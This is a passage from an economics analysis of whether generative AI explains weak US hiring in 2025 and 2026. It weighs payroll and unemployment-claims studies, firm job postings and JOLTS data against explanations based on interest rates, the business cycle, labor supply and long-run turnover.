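Controlling for interest-rate sensitivity, as measured by Zens and colleagues, barely changes the gap, but controlling for education halves it. The payroll data fit two explanations. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates in general. Or education may be part of how AI has its effect, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

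Post-pandemic normalization also explains part of the decline. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic gain, and the remaining 17 took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level. Relative employment also kept falling after interest rates stopped rising and began to fall, which is hard to explain by the rate rises alone.

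Over-hiring at technology companies is not enough to explain the relative decline either. Excluding the information industry and computer systems design reduces it only from 19.3 to 16.6 points, in a slightly different sample of firms.

A more basic doubt is whether ADP's clients represent the country. They are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, it was only 2.2 points and not statistically different from zero. The two sources agree well for professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23.1 and 21.3 points. They disagree mainly on education, health and public administration. The finding is therefore more credible for the white-collar industries where AI use is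 high than for young workers as a whole.

Even taken at face value, the gap is small next to the fall in national hiring. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022. A gap of 21 percent of that group's initial employment is therefore at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs, or roughly 0.03 percent of employment a month over 43 months. The hires rate fell by 0.7 percentage points between November 2022 and December 2025. This rough calculation leaves out missing workers who have since turned 26, the further hires that each hire can set off, and hiring that employers cut equally in exposed and unexposed jobs, for example to pay for AI investment. But the effect would have to be many times larger to account for most of the decline.

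### Unemployment claims and the policy rate

Frank and colleagues, whose work was partly funded by Microsoft, tested the timing with monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. They estimated the risk of being unemployed and on benefits for each state and each of 22 broad occupation groups by dividing the number of people claiming benefits by employment. In the October 19, 2026 version of the paper, this risk began rising in exposed occupations in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then leveled off.

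A statistical search for sudden changes in risk found one in April 2022 at every level of AI exposure, which makes that spring a turning point for the whole labor market. Risk was also at its post-pandemic low then, so part of the later rise was a return to normal. The search found another change between April and June 2023 in the three most exposed fifths, but this time risk flattened or fell.

Exposed workers usually have a much lower risk of claiming benefits than others, and that advantage shrank after 2022. To find out why, Frank and colleagues estimated models of this general form:

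log₁₀(risk) = a × exposure + b × (exposure × policy rate) + c × (exposure × after ChatGPT) + other terms

The coefficient b measures whether the advantage of exposed workers changes with the policy rate, and c measures whether it changed once ChatGPT was available. In a version without the ChatGPT terms, a is −0.467 and b is 0.075. At a policy rate of zero, a fully exposed occupation has 10^−0.467, or 0.34, times the risk of an unexposed one, so its risk is 66 percent lower. At a rate of 5 percent, the exponent is −0.467 + 5 × 0.075 = −0.092, and the risk is 19 percent lower.

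The result for ChatGPT depends on whether the model includes b. When b is left out, c is 0.261 and highly significant, which looks like AI harming exposed workers. Adding b changes c to −0.110, which is not significant, and the ChatGPT-era terms that involve exposure then add less than 0.001 to the share of variation the model explains.

This is a serious problem for any study that treats November 2022 as the start of AI's effect and ignores interest rates, but it does not prove that interest rates were the cause. Before ChatGPT's release, the policy rate had been above 3 percent in only two months of the data, October and November 2022, so the periods of high rates and of ChatGPT almost coincide. Frank and colleagues stressed this and did not interpret the rate coefficient as causal. Anything else that changed at about the same time, including the end of the hiring boom, could produce a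 similar result.

Because claims data are a poor measure of missing hires, Frank and colleagues also examined LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of newly started jobs in the most exposed occupations than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. For the class of 2021, it appeared within a few months of graduation, before the Fed began raising rates, so higher interest rates do not easily explain it either. Recent graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a broader problem than AI exposure.

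However, Dominski and Lee's *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), whose data now run to mid-2026, found no evidence that exposed occupations were already losing young workers before generative AI. A comparison that starts in the pandemic can make the decline appear to begin earlier, because young people in less exposed occupations lost far more jobs then and their recovery counts as a relative loss for exposed occupations. In the paper's estimates, the relative decline appears after generative AI reached workplaces and is largest in periods ending in 2026.

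### Do employers that use AI post fewer jobs?

In a March Federal Reserve research note, *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) looked at reported AI use rather than exposure. For 72 industries, they compared the share of businesses that reported using AI in a Census Bureau survey with the number of Lightcast job postings 1, 3, 6 and 12 months later. They also looked at about 1.05 million individual firms, counting a firm as an adopter if its earlier postings had listed AI or machine-learning skills. The data run from September 2023 to November 2025.

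Neither comparison showed fewer postings where AI adoption was higher. The firm-level estimates were mostly positive but tiny. Liu and Webber advised against reading them as cause and effect, but if read that way, they would imply that AI raised postings by about 0.1 percent or less in 2025. The industry estimates were much less precise. At the six-month lag, the 95 percent confidence interval extended to about −0.40, which would mean 4 percent fewer postings at the average adoption rate of 10 percent. The industry comparison therefore makes a very large effect of AI use unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

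The firm-level result is also evidence against crowding out, because companies that were cutting recruitment to pay for AI should have posted fewer jobs overall. But firms that ask for machine-learning skills are unusual adopters, since they build AI or use it intensively. The measure misses a call center that buys a chatbot and stops replacing staff who leave. Growing firms may also be more likely to invest in AI, which would hide a negative effect. And an employer that delays hiring until it knows what AI can do counts as a non-adopter, so its missing postings would make adopters look better by comparison.

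Liu and Webber warned that their totals could hide losses in particular occupations. If AI had sharply reduced demand for some jobs, they wrote, firms had so far made up for it by advertising others. Their result is therefore compatible with the Stanford finding. A company that advertises for five fewer junior programmers and five more electricians has the same number of postings, even though new computer science graduates have fewer jobs to apply for.

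## Later in 2026: low hiring continues and other causes are proposed

Hiring barely changed in 2026. From January to October, employers hired an average of 5.28 million people a month, compared with 5.25 million in 2025, and the hires rate averaged 3.3 percent in both periods. The table gives the latest figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and, for March hires, from FRED. The October figures and the March openings rate are first estimates.

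| 2026 | Hires, thousands | Hires rate, % | Job openings rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5,347 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| February | 4,899 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| March | 5,535 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| April | 5,215 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| May | 5,252 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| June | 5,332 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| July | 5,146 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| August | 5,271 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| September | 5,469 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| October | 5,365 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

### February, March and the trouble with single months

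The February hiring rate was the lowest since April 2020, when the pandemic had closed much of the economy. "It's a brutal job market," the economist Heather Long told Roytburg (2026), in *Hiring just hit a level not seen*. But five weeks later, the Washington Examiner published *Hiring jumps to highest rate since early 2024* (2026).

Hires fell by 448,000 in February and rose by 636,000 in March, changes too large for sampling error alone to explain. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hires estimated rate and level changes between February 2026 and March 2026* (2026), a monthly change in total hires must reach 355,000 to be statistically significant. But a real change can reflect temporary disruptions more than the state of the economy. Skanda Amarnath of the research group Employ America told Roytburg that one-off events, mainly bad weather and health care strikes, explained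 perhaps 50 to 60 percent of the February drop. If snow delays a construction crew's start from February into March, hiring looks too weak in February and too strong in March. Hires averaged 5.2 million a month over the two months, or 3.3 percent of employment, the same as in 2025.

Revisions add to the problem, as the April data show. The first estimate for April, according to FRED, was 5.116 million hires, a significant drop of 419,000 from March. The Bureau later raised the April figure by 99,000, which reduced the drop to 320,000, below the threshold for significance.

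One explanation of the March data did involve AI. Employers in professional and business services laid off 527,000 people that month, more than any other sector, but also hired over a million. Nicole Bachaud, an economist at the job site ZipRecruiter, said in HR Brew's *Professional and business services sector led on hirings, firings in March* that AI was "creating more turnover as jobs change". She may be right about technology jobs, but in April the sector's layoffs fell to 448,000 and its hires to 955,000, so the burst of turnover had mostly passed. The March increase in hires was also slightly too small to be statistically significant.

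A twelve-month average avoids most of these problems. Ehsan (2026), in *Job Openings Are Rising, but Hiring Is the Slowest Since 2013*, calculated that this average was 3.31 percent by September, below the 3.37 percent of 2013 and equal to the average for 2012.

### Openings rose in October, but hires did not

The October release showed more job openings in white-collar industries but no change in the overall hires rate. Irwin (2026) reported in *Job openings jump in AI-vulnerable fields* that openings had risen by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Total openings rose by 214,000, and the openings rate was 4.6 percent, matching April's rate as the highest since May 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics listed the increase in finance among its notable changes, but not the one in professional and business services. It described hires as little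 changed in every industry.

If employers fill jobs more slowly, each vacancy stays in the count for longer, and openings rise even if employers are creating no more positions than before. Dividing openings by monthly hires gives a rough idea of how long a vacancy lasts. In December 2025 the result was 1.24 months (6.55 million ÷ 5.27 million), or about 37 days. In October 2026 it was about 1.43 months, or 43 days. Slower filling could therefore account for nearly all of the increase in openings over those ten months. (The division is only approximate because employers make some hires without ever reporting an opening.)

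Employers may be slower to hire because they can't find the right people, because they have become choosier, or because they advertise before they are sure they want to hire. Demand may also have picked up, and hires may follow. Hires didn't follow when openings jumped to 7.6 million in April, and the hires rate stayed between 3.2 and 3.4 percent for the next four months.

Finance is a particularly bad place to look for an early signal. Openings in finance and insurance rose from 129,000 in December to 428,000 in March, then fell to 260,000 in May, while monthly hires stayed between 101,000 and 136,000. Other sources don't always show openings moving in the same direction as JOLTS. In September, JOLTS openings rose by 333,000, but Revelio Labs' *Job Openings* (2026), which counts online postings, showed a 1.8 percent fall, with professional and business services among the sectors that lost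 the most.

In finance, the data on hires are less encouraging than the data on openings. The table compares hires rates, in percent, for three months where the Bureau of Labor Statistics has published figures in both years.

| Industry | Mar 2025 | Mar 2026 | Jul 2025 | Jul 2026 | Sep 2025 | Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nonfarm | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Finance and insurance | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
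| Information | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Professional and business services | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

In finance and insurance, the hiring rate was 0.6 points lower in all three comparisons. None of these gaps would be statistically significant alone, and one unlucky sample could affect all three. Still, this is the clearest decline among the white-collar industries. It is what one would expect if AI were reducing the need for analysts and claims processors, but most of it matches a fall in separations. Between September 2025 and September 2026, monthly hires fell by 48,000 and separations by 39,000, so employers mainly had fewer people to replace.

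"Low-hire, low-fire" is a poor description of the information industry. Its hires rate averaged 2.8 percent from January to September, higher than the 2.5 percent of 2023, but its layoffs rate averaged 1.9 percent from January to July, compared with 1.0 to 1.2 percent for the whole economy. Over the nine months to September, roughly 80,000 more people left the industry than joined it, equal to about 3 percent of its jobs. In October its layoffs rose by 25,000, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted as a notable change. If AI is shrinking the industry, it is doing so more through layoffs than through hiring freezes, although the category extends well beyond technology firms.

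### Did hiring follow interest rates?

If high interest rates were the main reason for low hiring, hiring should have picked up as rates fell. The Federal Reserve began cutting its policy rate in September 2024, and three more cuts in late 2025 brought the top of its target range to 3.75 percent, down from 5.5 percent. According to Fortune (2025), it made the last of these cuts partly because the job market looked shaky, even though inflation was still above its 2 percent target.

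The hires rate was 3.2 or 3.3 percent in every month from August to December 2025, according to FRED, and it averaged 3.3 percent in 2026. Monetary policy usually takes a year or more to have its full effect, so the interest rate cuts of late 2025 might not affect hiring until 2027. That lag doesn't explain why hiring stayed low after the full percentage point of cuts in 2024. By October 2026 those cuts were almost two years old, and the hires rate was at most a tenth of a point higher than in January 2025.

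The best argument for the interest-rate explanation is that borrowing never became cheap. Companies and home buyers pay long-term rates, which can stay high when the policy rate falls. Ehsan reported that the yield on ten-year government bonds reached 4.96 percent in early November 2026. War with Iran also pushed up energy prices from the spring, which may have offset some of the benefit of the rate cuts. So the lack of a recovery is evidence against a simple link between the policy rate and hiring, but it does not rule out that financing costs held hiring down.

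According to Ehsan, the Fed then reversed course and raised the top of its interest rate range to 4 percent in September 2026. Cory Stahle of the job site Indeed said this was making it more expensive for employers to turn hiring plans into hires. The hires rate was 3.4 percent in both September and October, slightly above August, but a month is hardly long enough for such an effect to appear in the data. Marketplace's *What a "little changed" job market looks like from a recruiting perspective* (2026) reported that the Fed was likely to raise rates again in December to bring down inflation. Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, expected conditions for white-collar and entry-level workers to "really get worse".

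Commenting on the July figures, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research arm, noted that occupations with high AI exposure had led the decline in postings after 2022 and then led the rebound over the past year. If AI were simply replacing workers, postings in these occupations should not have rebounded in a year when AI systems became much more capable. The pattern would better fit a cyclical slump followed by a partial recovery, or a change in what employers want, if the new postings require different skills from the ones that disappeared.

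### The business cycle and the long decline in turnover

William Rodgers and Alice Kassens defended a cyclical explanation in the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026). They argued that employers who struggled to find staff in a tight market keep them when demand cools and save money by not hiring, which hurts people without jobs most. Since April 2023, which they treat as the tightest point of the market, the employed share of 18- to 24-year-olds had fallen substantially, while the share of 25- to 64-year-olds had changed little. Among new college graduates, it had fallen by 3.2 percentage points.

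This account does not rule AI out, because Rodgers and Kassens compared age groups, not occupations. An AI effect on entry-level jobs would produce the same gap between young and old, which is why the dispute over the *Canaries* paper centered on comparisons between occupations with more and less exposure to AI. The length of the slump is also hard to explain as cyclical. Cycles end in recovery or recession, and by October 2026 the hires rate had been close to 3.3 percent for nearly two years without either.

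Bruce Fallick of the Cleveland Fed saw little reason to expect a rebound, because hires and separations have been falling since at least the mid-1990s in both the government's household survey and separate Census Bureau data. In earlier research he cited, the decline in labor market fluidity began in the early 1980s or before and appeared across most types of workers and sectors. Perhaps half of the decline comes from demographic change, mainly an older and better-educated population, since such workers change jobs less often. Economists do not fully understand the other half.

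Fallick's explanation has an advantage over the cyclical one because it accounts for low hires, low quits and low layoffs together. But hiring has recently fallen faster than the long-term trend can explain. The hires rate fell from 3.9 percent in 2019 to 3.3 percent in 2025, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. If it had been falling at that pace since 2000, it would have averaged about 4.5 percent over the first quarter of the century. The actual average was 3.7 percent, and recessions are unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the long-term trend must be slower. It can explain why the normal hires rate is now somewhat lower than in 2019 and may never return to that level, but something else must have caused most of the half-point drop between 2023 and 2025.

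### Too few workers, or workers who stay put

Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) put more weight on labor supply. In its analysis of the June data, it noted that the labor force had been shrinking since the end of 2025, mostly because there were fewer foreign-born workers, and suggested that this was reducing hires in some sectors. Its main example was leisure and hospitality, where employers hired 174,000 fewer people in June than a year earlier.

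Job openings in leisure and hospitality fell from 1.15 million in September 2025 to 779,000 in September 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported. That looks like weaker demand rather than a shortage of workers, which should leave hotels and restaurants with unfilled vacancies, by the same logic that Waller used in 2025. Hires in the sector also rose by 163,000 in September 2026, which would be surprising if employers couldn't find workers.

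The case for a shortage is better for the economy as a whole. In the year to October, total openings rose by 569,000 and quits by 320,000, which fits a shortage, but according to Stahle pay was still trailing inflation. Even a shortage could explain only part of the low hires rate. When net job growth slows from 150,000 a month to zero, the hires rate falls by about 0.1 percentage points (150,000 ÷ 158 million), while the shortfall since 2019 is 0.6 points. Amarnath suggested that lower immigration also reduces hiring indirectly, because slower population growth means fewer people changing jobs, but the size of this effect is unclear.

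Remote work may give people another reason to stay in their jobs. Jill Eubank of the staffing agency Randstad told Marketplace that an extra $10,000 used to be enough to lure someone away, but that employed workers now seldom move for money and are more interested in flexibility. Someone who already works from home would lose that flexibility by moving to an employer that wants people in the office. This could help explain why the quits rate in professional and business services fell from 3.0 percent in 2019 to about 2.0 percent in the first seven months of 2026. But quits rose to a record after remote work spread in 2020, so remote work could have caused the later decline only if flexible jobs became harder to replace once employers began calling staff back. It also explains little about factories and restaurants, where few people can work from home.

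### Are layoffs really low?

Dallas Fed economists Cheremukhin and Rincker argued in *Climbing the employment ladder tough when bottom rung is broken* that the labor market was low-hire but not low-fire. An aging workforce should reduce both hiring and layoffs, because older workers tend to be settled in their jobs. The economists therefore compared current rates with estimated long-run trends instead of with past booms. By that standard, firing was above normal and hiring from unemployment was below normal.

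They then simulated unemployment with only some of the flows into and out of work changing. The unemployment rate rose by 0.83 percentage points between December 2023 and November 2025. The increase in firing alone would have raised it by 0.40 points, and the decline in hiring alone by 0.49. Cheremukhin and Rincker concluded that changes in labor supply and job switching had virtually no effect. This conclusion is a little too strong, because unemployment fell by 0.29 points in their simulation with both firing and hiring held constant.

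Cheremukhin and Rincker could also separate people hired out of unemployment from people changing jobs, which JOLTS can't do. They found that moves between jobs had recovered in 2025 while the unemployed still struggled to find work. Normally a senior worker's departure leads to a series of promotions that ends with a vacancy for a beginner, but this link had weakened. They listed three possible reasons but did not test which was right: the unemployed may lack skills that AI has made necessary, firms that over-hired in 2022 may be shrinking by not replacing people who leave, or cautious employers may prefer applicants who already have a job.

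JOLTS offers only partial support. If moves between jobs recovered in 2025, quits should have risen, yet the quits rate fell from 2.2 percent in March to 2.0 percent in December. The layoffs rate was 1.0 percent in October 2026, below its 2019 level of 1.2 percent. It could still be high relative to its trend, but that depends on how far the normal rate has fallen, an estimate Cheremukhin and Rincker themselves called imprecise. Conditions have also improved since their data end, with unemployment falling from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.1 percent in October 2026.

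### How a large effect in one occupation can disappear

None of these explanations rules out a sharp drop in hiring for particular jobs. Suppose an occupation makes up 1 percent of employment and its workers change jobs as often as everyone else. Employers would hire about 54,000 of them a month. If AI reduced that by a quarter, hires would fall by about 13,500 a month, and the national hires rate would fall by less than 0.01 percentage points. Even if employers stopped hiring in the occupation, the loss would be less than a sixth of the smallest monthly change the Bureau calls significant, which is 355,000 hires.

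The effect on juniors could be far worse than the average for the occupation. If a third of new hires are juniors, and employers keep hiring experienced people as before, a 25% drop in overall hiring means a 75% drop in junior hiring. Employers may also hire other staff instead, as Liu and Webber suggested, which would leave total hires unchanged.

Industry data are of limited help because the monthly estimates are imprecise. The information industry hired an average of 79,000 people a month between January and September, and its monthly hires have to change by about 32,000 to pass the Bureau of Labor Statistics test for statistical significance. If its employers cut hiring by a third from one month to the next, the survey could not distinguish the cut from sampling error.
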